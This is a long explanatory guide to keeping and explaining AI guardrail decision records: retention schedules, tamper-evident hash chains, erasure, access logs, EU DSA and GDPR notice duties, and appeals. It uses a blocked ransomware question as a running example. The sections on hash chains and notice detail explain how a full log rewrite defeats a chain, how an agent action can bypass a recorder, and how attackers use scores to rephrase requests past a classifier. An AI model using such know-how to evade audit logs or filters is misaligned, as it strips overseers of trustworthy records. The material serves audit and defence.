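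OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the users were.

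*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for what they called hiding and destroying evidence. A company can answer such an accusation more easily if it has kept a log of its deletions, with the date of each and the rule behind it.

Most duties to preserve records, which lawyers call legal holds, are far smaller. Anthropic received seven government preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Under US law, an agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal authority to obtain the data. The software that deletes records therefore has to be able to skip one account and still delete records from the others.

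### A tiered schedule

A single period for the whole decision record works badly. Thirty days is too short for a complaint, and two years is too long to keep most people's conversations. A company can split the record by sensitivity and use, for example like this:

| Material | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of allowed messages, with context | 30 days | Staff need time to judge whether the guardrail should have blocked them |
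| Blocked messages, with context and the classifier's stated reason | 7 months | Users have six months to complain, and opening a case takes time |
| Scores, thresholds, versions, labels, effects and digests of the content | 2 years | Auditors compare error rates between versions |
| Everything connected with an open appeal, incident or legal hold | Until the case ends | Nobody can recreate it later |

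A digest is a short code computed from the content that can later be used to check whether a copy matches the original. The classifier's stated reason should be grouped with the content because it often reveals what the content was. For example, "User asks how to control which files ransomware encrypts" reveals most of what the administrator wrote. The scores reveal less, but they remain personal data as long as the record links them to her account.

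If the company later uses a block as a ground for suspending the account, it should restart the seven-month retention period for that block's records, because the user has six months from the suspension notice to contest the suspension, and that notice may come weeks after the block. The company should also keep the classifier and policy text used to judge a message for at least as long as the message itself, because a reviewer can't replay the decision without them.

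Opening a case has to freeze more than the disputed message. When the administrator appealed on 15 May, the freeze should have covered her messages from 09:40, 09:42 and 09:45, the replies, filter version 3.2 and malware policy 12. The company replaced the filter the next day, so a freeze that waited for a reviewer to pick up the case would have come too late. In an agent incident, the freeze should cover the whole session, including the tool calls that the guardrail allowed. Each freeze also needs a named owner and a review date, because records under a forgotten freeze are kept permanently.

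### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who can edit the records can also hide a mistake. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tamper-evident trail as one in which later changes, deletions and gaps are detectable. Engineers usually build one with a cryptographic hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length code called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always produces the same digest, but changing a single comma produces an unrelated one, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same digest. Companies often match photographs with a different kind of hash that tolerates small edits.

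In a hash chain, each entry stores a code computed from the new record and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging the actions of AI agents, uses this formula. The example below uses invented four-character codes instead of real ones.

| Entry | Record | Stored code | Code recomputed after the edit |
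|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May, 09:42: score 0.83, blocked | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | 14 May, 09:45: score 0.78, allowed | b7c2 | 09de |
| 3 | 15 May: user appeals | e530 | 61a8 |

Suppose an employee wants to conceal that the rephrased request got through, and changes "allowed" to "blocked" in entry 2.

1. A checker recomputes entry 1 and gets 4f1a, which matches the stored code.
2. The checker combines 4f1a with the edited record 2 and gets 09de. The stored code is b7c2, so the edit is exposed.
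3. A more careful employee replaces b7c2 with 09de. Entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 depends on it and gives 61a8 instead of e530.
4. The employee replaces e530 with 61a8 as well. Every entry now matches, and the chain looks perfect.

An employee who can rewrite the whole log can therefore defeat the chain. To prevent this, the company gives a copy of the latest code, e530, to someone outside its control on the evening of 15 May. If the records are unaltered, recomputing the chain up to entry 3 will always produce e530, because later entries do not change that code. The outside copy also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. Without it, an employee could remove the appeal in entry 3 and leave a shorter chain with no visible fault.

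*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of both weaknesses. The researchers altered a log of 10,000 simulated agent events at ten positions, including the last two. In their version of the chain, each entry stores only the code of the entry before it, so nothing protects the last entry. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the last. The researchers also created ten forks, in which an operator keeps two histories that share a beginning and shows a different one to each party. The chain detected none of the forks because each history was internally consistent. Comparing the histories with codes stored externally exposed all ten. Using simulated events matters little here because the detection rates depend almost entirely on how the chain works.

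The outside party can be a regulator, a public blockchain, a public log that many organisations can inspect, or a timestamping service, which signs a code together with the time it received it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain useful mainly when two organisations are in dispute and have never agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is sufficient. A timestamping service is probably enough for a chatbot company that answers to a known regulator. *Mandato* notes that timestamps from a qualified provider also carry a legal presumption of integrity in the EU.

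Lodging a code for every entry would be wasteful, so companies can lodge one for each batch. The software builds a Merkle tree from the batch by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one code remains. To show that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the company needs to disclose only that entry and seven codes from the tree. The administrator could therefore check her own record without seeing anybody else's.

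The batch size determines how long a recent entry stays unprotected. At one event per second, that is up to 100 seconds for a batch of 100 and up to about 17 minutes for a batch of 1,000. Processing time, storage and fees are small either way. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and they project that recording the codes for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30. At 512 bytes each, a million decisions a day would fill less than 200 gigabytes in a year.

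### What the chain cannot show

A chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was wrong. If a bug records a blocked message as "allowed", the chain preserves the error. An attacker who has taken over the machine can also write false entries that fit the chain, so an investigator can rely only on entries written before the break-in.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. This can be true only in the narrow sense that nobody removed an entry after the operator lodged its code. Bindschaedler and colleagues more carefully exclude completeness from their goals, because an agent's action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace to protect.

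An investigator can look for missing events by comparing the log with an independent count. If a database server received 412 commands from an agent and the agent's log contains 409 tool calls to that server, three commands need an explanation. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a stronger check for the future, using special hardware to prove that the recorder was running an approved, unmodified version of its software. This would make a bypass harder, but they acknowledge that an attacker might steal the hardware's key or find a way around it.

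### Erasing content without breaking the chain

If the chain included the administrator's message itself, erasing the message would change the code of its entry and break every later link. The company can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only its digest in the chained record. The digest then stays after the message is erased, and the chain can still be verified. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) uses this approach to combine erasure with a lasting audit trail, but leaves open whether a given system would satisfy Article 17 of the GDPR.

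The doubt is reasonable, because a digest can reveal a short message. Anyone with access to the log could hash a list of likely questions, such as "Do I have HIV?", and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each message before hashing it, store the string with the message, and erase both together. Without the string, guessing the message is infeasible. The company could also give the user the string with the block notice. She could then prove months later that her copy matches the message the classifier judged, even if the company had erased its own copy or had never stored one because of a zero data retention agreement.

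Another method is to encrypt each message and erase it by destroying the key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, software computes each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recompute an event key that has been deleted. To erase one message permanently, the company has to re-encrypt whatever it still needs from that batch and then destroy the batch key. Separate random keys would avoid this, but the company would have to store and protect many more keys.

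Deletion also needs to cover backups. A message that remains in last month's backup has not been erased, and restoring that backup may bring it back into the live system. After a restore, staff can use the company's deletion log to repeat the deletions.

### Who may read and copy the records

A chain of custody is an unbroken account of who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. For guardrail records, it starts with limiting access. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag. Each access creates an entry in a log that the reviewers cannot change or suppress.

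Companies should also divide control over the records among different people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites two controls from a widely used security catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency: AC-5 (separation of duties) and AU-9 (protection of audit information). Applied to guardrails, these controls suggest that an engineer who tunes the classifier should not be able to edit its decision records, and that an appeal reviewer should be able to read the records and add a finding but not change the original entry. No one whose access is recorded in the access log should administer it.

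An access entry should contain the reader's identity, the time, the case number and the records opened. The case number makes misuse easier to find. If a reviewer opened 60 conversations last week and only 45 belonged to their assigned cases, a supervisor can ask about the other 15.

Evidence often leaves the system as a copy. Before sending a copy, the company should compute its digest and record it with the date, the sender and the recipient. The recipient computes the digest again on arrival. If the two digests match, nobody altered the file on the way. The recipient can repeat the check before relying on the file, even a year later.

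Different recipients also need different copies of the record. The administrator should get her own messages, the rule the company applied and the effect of the decision. The company may want to withhold the exact score and threshold, since an attacker could use them to work out how far to rephrase a request. An appeal reviewer needs the full conversation but rarely the user's name or payment details. A regulator checking error rates can use a sample in which random codes replace the account names, though one investigating a particular case may have the legal power to demand the originals.

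Redacting a file changes its digest, so the redacted copy no longer matches the chained record. The company can avoid this by hashing each field separately and chaining those digests. The recipient can then verify every visible field against the chain and sees only a digest for each hidden field. *Mandato* does something similar for sensitive details of tool calls, which the operator can disclose later if a dispute depends on them. Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme discloses whole events, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only those three keys and cannot compute the rest. This protection depends on the operator's cooperation with the audit, because a court that obtained a batch key could read every event in that batch.

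## Telling the person what was decided and why

The notice is the only part of the decision record that most affected people see, and they have to decide from it whether to appeal. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act sets the minimum content of this notice, which the Act calls a statement of reasons. It applies to hosting services, which store information for their users, regardless of company size. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI chatbot is a hosting service, but the article is a useful checklist for any company that runs a guardrail.

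### What Article 17 requires

When a hosting service restricts a user because information they provided is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give them a statement by the date the restriction begins. This duty covers four kinds of restriction: limiting the visibility of specific content, limiting payments, suspending or ending the service in whole or in part, and suspending or ending the account. The European Commission had first proposed to cover only removing content and blocking access to it, as Husovec recounts in *Fair Moderation Process* (2024).

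The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the following information:

- The restriction itself and, where relevant, its duration and the countries where it applies. A user who reads only "your account is restricted" can't tell whether it will be back next week.
- The facts the company relied on, including whether somebody reported the content or the company found it. The company names the person who reported it only where strictly necessary. Husovec's example is defamation, where users cannot defend themselves without knowing whose reputation they allegedly damaged.
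- Any use of automated means, both in finding the content and in making the decision. A classifier may have flagged a message that a person then judged, or software may have done both.
- For allegedly illegal content, the law in question and why the content breaks it.
- For content that breaks the company's own terms, the clause in question and why the content is incompatible with it. Most guardrail decisions belong here, because company policies usually forbid more than the law does.
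- The available routes of redress, which may include an internal complaint, an out-of-court dispute body and the courts.

The statement must also be as precise as reasonably possible and let the user use those routes effectively. A notice that cites the right clause but doesn't identify the message would probably fail this test, because the user wouldn't know which message to defend.

Software may write and send the statement, and Husovec expects large platforms to automate this. A company can fill in most of the statement from the decision record, but it should not copy in the classifier's machine-written reason as fact, because the user may then spend the whole appeal rebutting something that did not influence the decision.

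There are three exceptions. The company doesn't have to give a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, which could apply to someone who uses a chatbot without logging in. It also doesn't have to give one for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as the output of spam bots. Husovec considers this exception narrow because it doesn't cover, for example, automated war propaganda, which is deceptive but not commercial. Finally, Article 17 doesn't apply when the company acts on an official order under Article 9, which has its own rules on explaining the order to the user.

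### Two notices for one suspension

Suppose that the school network administrator in the ransomware example lives in the EU, and that Article 17 and the Act's complaint rules apply to her chatbot. On 3 June, after her third blocked message, the company's software suspends her account and sends this notice:

> We have suspended your account because of activity that violates our usage policies. We take safety seriously. If you think this is a mistake, please contact support.

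She doesn't know how long the suspension will last, what she did or which policy she broke. Nor does she know whether a person has looked at her case. Her appeal will have to defend everything she has typed in recent weeks. An adequate statement for the same suspension could look like this:

> On 3 June 2026 at 10:15 UTC we suspended your account in all countries until 17 June 2026 at 10:15 UTC. Until then you cannot send messages, but you can read and download your earlier conversations. Under section 9 of our terms, we suspend an account when our filter blocks three of its messages within 30 days. The filter blocked "The ransomware encrypts the backups first. How does it find them, and how do I make it skip them?" on 14 May at 09:42 UTC, "What does it do when it can't reach a network drive?" on 27 May at 13:05 UTC, and "Which file types does it go for first?" on 2 June at 16:31 UTC. It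 classified each message as a request for help with building malware, which section 4 of our malware policy forbids. Nobody reported you. Software found the messages and suspended the account, and no person has reviewed the suspension. You can complain to us free of charge until 3 December 2026, using the form below. You can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body or to court.

The administrator can now find the mistake herself. The company reversed the 14 May block on 18 May, so only two of the three messages should have counted, but the suspension software had evidently never received the correction. She can also explain that she sent the other two messages while working out what the ransomware had damaged. She doesn't need the score of 0.83 or the threshold of 0.80 to do either.

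The statement says only that the filter "classified" the messages as requests for help with malware, which the company knows from its record. Telling the person "you tried to build malware" would be an accusation that nobody has checked.

### The copy for the public database

Article 24(5) also requires online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' content to the public, to send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public database, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Small and micro enterprises are exempt. Hosting services that are not online platforms must give the user a statement but do not send it to the database, which has been running since 25 September 2023, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

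The user's statement and the public entry cannot be identical. Platforms may not submit personal data, so the company would have to leave the administrator's messages, which give details of an attack on her school, out of the public entry. It could write instead that the user had sent three messages about how ransomware selects files. If the company drafts a single text for both, it will probably write the vaguer one, and the user will lose the detail she needs. It's better to write the user's statement first and derive the public entry from it.

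### Which AI services the Act covers

The Act's duties depend on what a service does, and one product can belong to several classes.

| Class | What it does | Main duties relevant here | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores information that users provide, at their request | Articles 16 to 18: handling reports of illegal content, statements of reasons, alerting authorities to certain suspected crimes | A chatbot that keeps users' conversations |
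| Online platform | Hosts information and also spreads it to the public at the user's request | The hosting duties, plus Articles 20, 21, 23 and 24(5): complaints, disputes, misuse, the public database | A public catalogue of custom chatbots |
| Online search engine | Searches, in principle, all websites | Articles 14 and 15: clear terms and transparency reports, which all intermediary services owe | A chatbot's web search |
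| Very large platform or search engine | Has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a designation by the Commission | Articles 34, 35, 37 and 40: risk assessment, risk reduction, independent audits, data access | ChatGPT |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

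Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million. They point out that many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. But they see a case for treating it as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of the search function.

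The designation requires OpenAI to study and reduce risks across the whole service, and gives auditors and researchers access to information. It does not give users a statement of reasons for every blocked prompt. Article 17, which concerns individual users, applies only if ChatGPT is also a hosting service.

The Act leaves room for argument on that point because it divides intermediary services into those that merely transmit data, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and those that host it, but does not assign search engines to any of these categories. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines belong with hosting services and that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts. They reason that people return to old conversations and continue them, so by using the service they implicitly ask it to store what they type. They also cite Hacker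 and colleagues (2023), who argue that users of such a model can hardly be said to provide the information because the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's replies but not for the prompts, which plainly come from the user.

The argument for hosting is persuasive for a saved chat history, but a provider that stores no prompts under zero data retention may not be hosting them. Its customers would then lack both a stored record and the right to a statement of reasons under Article 17.

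Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, a blocked prompt has to fit one of the four kinds of restriction. Only its author could see the prompt anyway, so the block hardly limits its visibility. A blocked reply is not information that the user provided. A lawyer could argue that the company has suspended part of the service, and Husovec's classification lends some support because it treats reduced speed as a service restriction. But one blocked message on an account that otherwise works is a weak example of a suspension.

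Suspending an account for forbidden prompts is a much clearer case, and removing a public custom GPT is the clearest. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which a user has added instructions and files. Any registered user can find a public one in OpenAI's catalogue, so Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this part of ChatGPT is an online platform. In their view, a conversation shared by link does not qualify, because it is not listed in a public directory.

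Article 17 less clearly covers bans on other grounds. For instance, Anthropic may close an account opened from an unsupported country. Article 17 covers restrictions based on information the user provided, and a location is not obviously such information. Husovec argues that the Act's definition of content moderation should extend to behaviour as well as content, but a company could reasonably dispute whether this brings every ban within Article 17.

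OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself as a covered service, along with ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's report for 2025 covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai and does not list them. It includes the blocking of web addresses by Anthropic's outside search provider, which suggests that web search is covered. A user whose Claude account is suspended over an ordinary chat cannot tell from the report whether Anthropic considers that chat covered.

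OpenAI's broader list also does not settle whether the company owes ChatGPT users a statement for each block. Search engines have to publish transparency reports too, so a company can list a product in one without accepting that duty. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so some of the users it reports as suspended may have lost nothing.

Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, that procedural rights should be stronger where a measure does more harm. This would suit chatbots well. A blocked message could come with one line identifying the rule and the content, while a suspended account would come with a full statement.

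### Explanations under the GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not the company is a hosting service. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, present their side and contest the result.

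Article 15 adds the right to ask for information, which in these cases includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person. A company normally has one month to answer. Unlike a statement of reasons, this explanation comes only on request, so it is of little use to someone who does not know about the decision.

A single blocked message would rarely have a significant enough effect, but losing an account that somebody needs for work might. Companies often reply that a person made the final decision, and the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person who was then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly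 on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score could count as the decision if a chatbot company's moderators nearly always follow it, though the case concerned credit, and one firm calculated the score while another refused the loan.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which of their personal data the system had used and how, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result.

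Replay can produce this kind of explanation for a guardrail. After the reviewer's tests, the company could tell the administrator, "The filter read your question without the message before it. With that message included, it would not have blocked you." She would learn far more from this than from a description of the classifier's architecture.

Article 86 of the AI Act provides a narrower right. A person can ask the deployer to explain the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It will therefore seldom help chatbot users, but a student accused of cheating because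 of an exam-monitoring classifier's output could rely on it.

### An unexplained restriction in court

In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied the Digital Services Act and the GDPR to an automated restriction in two judgments in *Mekić v X*. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, had posted on X in October 2023 about the EU's proposed law against child sexual abuse material. X's automated system wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation and made his account harder to find in searches. X did not notify him of the restriction at the time, and its first replies to his questions gave no specific reason.

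The court found that X had breached Article 17 by failing to provide a proper statement of reasons. It also found a breach of Article 12, which requires a point of contact where users can reach the company without relying solely on automated tools. In the GDPR case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision with a significant effect on Mekić, who used the account professionally, and held that X owed him an explanation under Article 15.

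An adequate statement would have been short. X needed to tell Mekić that it had reduced his account's visibility in search, which post had caused this, and that software had made the decision under the policy on child sexual exploitation. He could then have replied in one sentence that the post was about legislation. Without this information, he could only ask what had happened.

These first-instance rulings concern a social media platform that the Act clearly covers, so they don't show that a chatbot is a hosting service. The GDPR reasoning is easier to apply to AI companies because it doesn't depend on the type of service. A chatbot user would still have to show that the restriction was automated and significantly affected them.

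### Restrictions the user may not notice

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used visible rerouting for some subjects and a hidden restriction for another. Flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to the older Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised to tell users every time a request was rerouted. It expected rerouting to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

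The hidden restriction covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, the model's 319-page safety document. Under this policy, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective rather than switch to another model, and the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic might alter the prompt, shift the model's internal activity as it wrote, or use a small set of additional trained weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

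An engineer who received a weakened answer would have had no reason to appeal. She might have concluded that the model was bad at the task, or that she had asked a poor question. Developers who replied to Anthropic's later announcement added that hidden changes make it impossible to measure a model's performance, because nobody can tell which results the safeguard has affected. The missing complaints are a serious problem for an auditor, because a hidden safeguard could restrict many harmless requests without prompting any appeals.

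The criticism began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, described the measure as "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to the restriction itself, an objection that disclosure would not resolve, but even safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic complained about the secrecy.

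Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (ClaudeDevs) reproduces a post from the company's developer account, in which Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would also move visibly to Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change. In the apps, users now see which model has answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category that software can read.

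The API notice is easy to miss. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a blocked request returns a 200 response, the standard web code for success, and a reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes would treat the block as a normal reply. Users of a product built on the API will learn about the block only if the product's developers pass the reason on.

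According to the help page, the notice tells users that the model has switched, but the page doesn't mention any way to find out whether a file, a stored memory or a web page was the cause. Anthropic advises people to edit their message and try again, which won't help if the trigger is on page 40 of an attached report. If the notice identified the attachment, the user could remove it. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Users can therefore be charged for a request that was blocked by mistake, and a full account of the restriction would include the charge.

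It's doubtful whether Article 17 covers this kind of rerouting. The Act explicitly includes demoting content, so it can cover hidden restrictions on social media, but it has no equivalent for giving a user a weaker answer. The article also applies only when the company considers the user's information illegal or contrary to its terms, which may not be true of requests in Anthropic's safety margin. An honest notice for those requests would be "Your question breaks no rule, but this model does not answer questions of this kind."

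### How much detail helps an abuser

Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the restriction. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust. Anthropic expected this to mean more innocent users blocked by mistake, whereas it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly.

Companies can make a similar argument against detailed notices. Suppose an attacker sends three versions of a request for malware, which score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.82 against a blocking threshold of 0.80. If each notice includes the score, the attacker knows that the changes are working and that one more may be enough. If the notice also identifies the phrase that contributed most to the score, the attacker knows what to change. Automated software could repeat these steps in seconds. If the notices read only "blocked", the attacker couldn't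 tell from them that the third version came closer than the first.

The exception for spam in Article 17 shows that EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument. A spam network that received a separate explanation for each of 10,000 deleted accounts could learn a lot from them about how to avoid detection.

But this is mainly an argument against disclosing scores, thresholds and the features a classifier responds to. The administrator's adequate notice contained none of these. It identified a published rule and messages she had written. An attacker learns little from the same notice, because they already know what they sent and that it failed. The notice does reveal that three blocked messages lead to a suspension, but an attacker could find that out by testing a few accounts.

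Naming the content is even safer when the user did not write it. If an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page and a guardrail blocks the request that loads it, the notice goes to the victim, not the attacker, and the victim can close the page.

The reply is weaker when identifying the content also reveals how it was detected. Suppose a company closes 40 accounts because they all paid with the same card. If the notice mentions the card, the group will know to use separate cards next time. Mentioning only "coordinated activity" protects the method, but an innocent person, perhaps someone who paid for a relative's account, then can't explain the connection. The company could name the other accounts without disclosing how it linked them, but this may expose strangers' private data.

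Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A chatbot company could follow the same procedure in its own appeals. The user would receive the rule, the restriction and as much of the facts as is safe, and the notice would say that the company had withheld something. The reviewer would receive the whole record, including the card number, and could ask the user whether they had ever paid for someone else's account.

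## Handling an appeal

The school's network administrator fills in the complaint form on 4 June, the day after her suspension. The company now has to register her appeal, preserve the records, let her add context, assign a reviewer, decide, give reasons, repair the harm and correct similar cases. A company can neglect the last step for months without hearing about it, because the people it would help have not complained.

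### The legal minimum

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, to handle complaints about their decisions for free and to accept complaints for at least six months. Users can contest the removal or demotion of content, the suspension of a service or account, and restrictions on earning money (Council of the European Union, 2022). People who reported content can also complain if the platform left it up.

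The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the content breaks neither the law nor the terms, or that the user's conduct does not warrant the measure. A user can therefore admit that one message broke the rules and still argue that losing the account is too severe. The platform must give the user a reasoned decision, made under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Having a reviewer read each case clearly meets this standard. If a manager only spot-checks a machine's refusals, the manager could claim to supervise them, but most would still be made by automation alone.

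Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body, free or for a nominal fee. Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* encourage people to complain to the platform first but don't require it. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The decision does not bind either party, and the user can go to court at any stage.

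Article 23 protects platforms from abuse of the appeals process. After a warning, a platform must stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. It must judge each case individually, considering the number of such complaints, their share of the total, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. Losing an appeal is not abuse, and filing many appeals isn't necessarily abuse either. A security researcher whose work keeps triggering a bad classifier might file 40 justified appeals in a month.

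These three articles apply to online platforms, so they probably don't cover an ordinary private chat with an AI model. The companies largely decide for themselves which appeals from those chats to accept.

### Intake

A company first has to choose which decisions people can appeal and where to send the appeal. Anthropic has a separate route for each kind of restriction. A banned user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has paused clicks "Request a review", and someone who has received a warning sends an email. Banned users can also export their data, which helps with the appeal because they can check what they wrote, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. The help page describes no appeal against a single blocked message.

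OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It "may reassess" a decision in light of any information the user adds, and it reverses the measure if the appeal succeeds. The page sets no deadline and doesn't say whether a person will decide the appeal.

When a user appeals by email, staff have to work out which decision they mean. A form that lists the user's recent restrictions avoids this and also filters out messages that are not appeals. In *Appeals by Reporters*, Automattic, the company behind Tumblr, counts appeals from people who had reported content. It classes 144 of them, or 94%, as invalid because they did not contest any earlier decision. The numbers are small, and people whose own accounts are restricted may behave differently.

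Staff also need to know which system acted. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding agent. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that many developers concluded they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI. Google restored the account within a day. It said its protection against account hijacking had disabled the account by mistake, and that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage". Google says that when a user misuses its AI tools, it normally warns them and then disables only the tool concerned.

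If a record contains only "account disabled", an appeal like Noah's could easily go to the team that reviews AI misuse, which would search his prompts and find nothing to judge. The evidence for a suspected hijacking is in the login history, and the owner can often resolve the case by proving who they are. Google is therefore expanding verification by text message so that more people can lift such suspensions themselves. Noah's post had gone viral, and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix, but Sharma points out that most users have only the appeal form.

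When intake fails, people try other channels. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times contacted the company.

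### Freezing the records

The company has to decide which records to freeze. For the administrator's suspension, it needs to freeze all three blocked messages, the surrounding conversations, and the record of the 18 May reversal. If it freezes only the suspension record, the reviewer will find three identifiers for records that may soon be deleted.

Outside reviewers have had to decide appeals without seeing the disputed content. Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of users' wins at Appeals Centre Europe in its first months were default decisions, made because the platform had not provided the disputed post. YouTube withheld content because it lacked what it considered an adequate data-sharing agreement with the centre.

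A company could adopt the same default for its appeals and lift a restriction whenever it can't produce the content that led to it. Otherwise the company would benefit from losing its records. A dangerous user might get an account back, but the guardrails would still check whatever that user typed next. For the most serious accusations, the company could keep the restriction for a short, fixed period while it looks for other evidence.

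### Letting the person add context

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because they could not explain why they disagreed or supply evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Someone who had lost a Facebook page, for example, could not attach a document proving they owned it. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that the Commission had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms.

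The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding, and the company has four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta will add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

The commitments may not change how Meta decides appeals. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, wants to know who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work Meta will automate. She is also calling for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission itself says that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found that Meta complies with the rules (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

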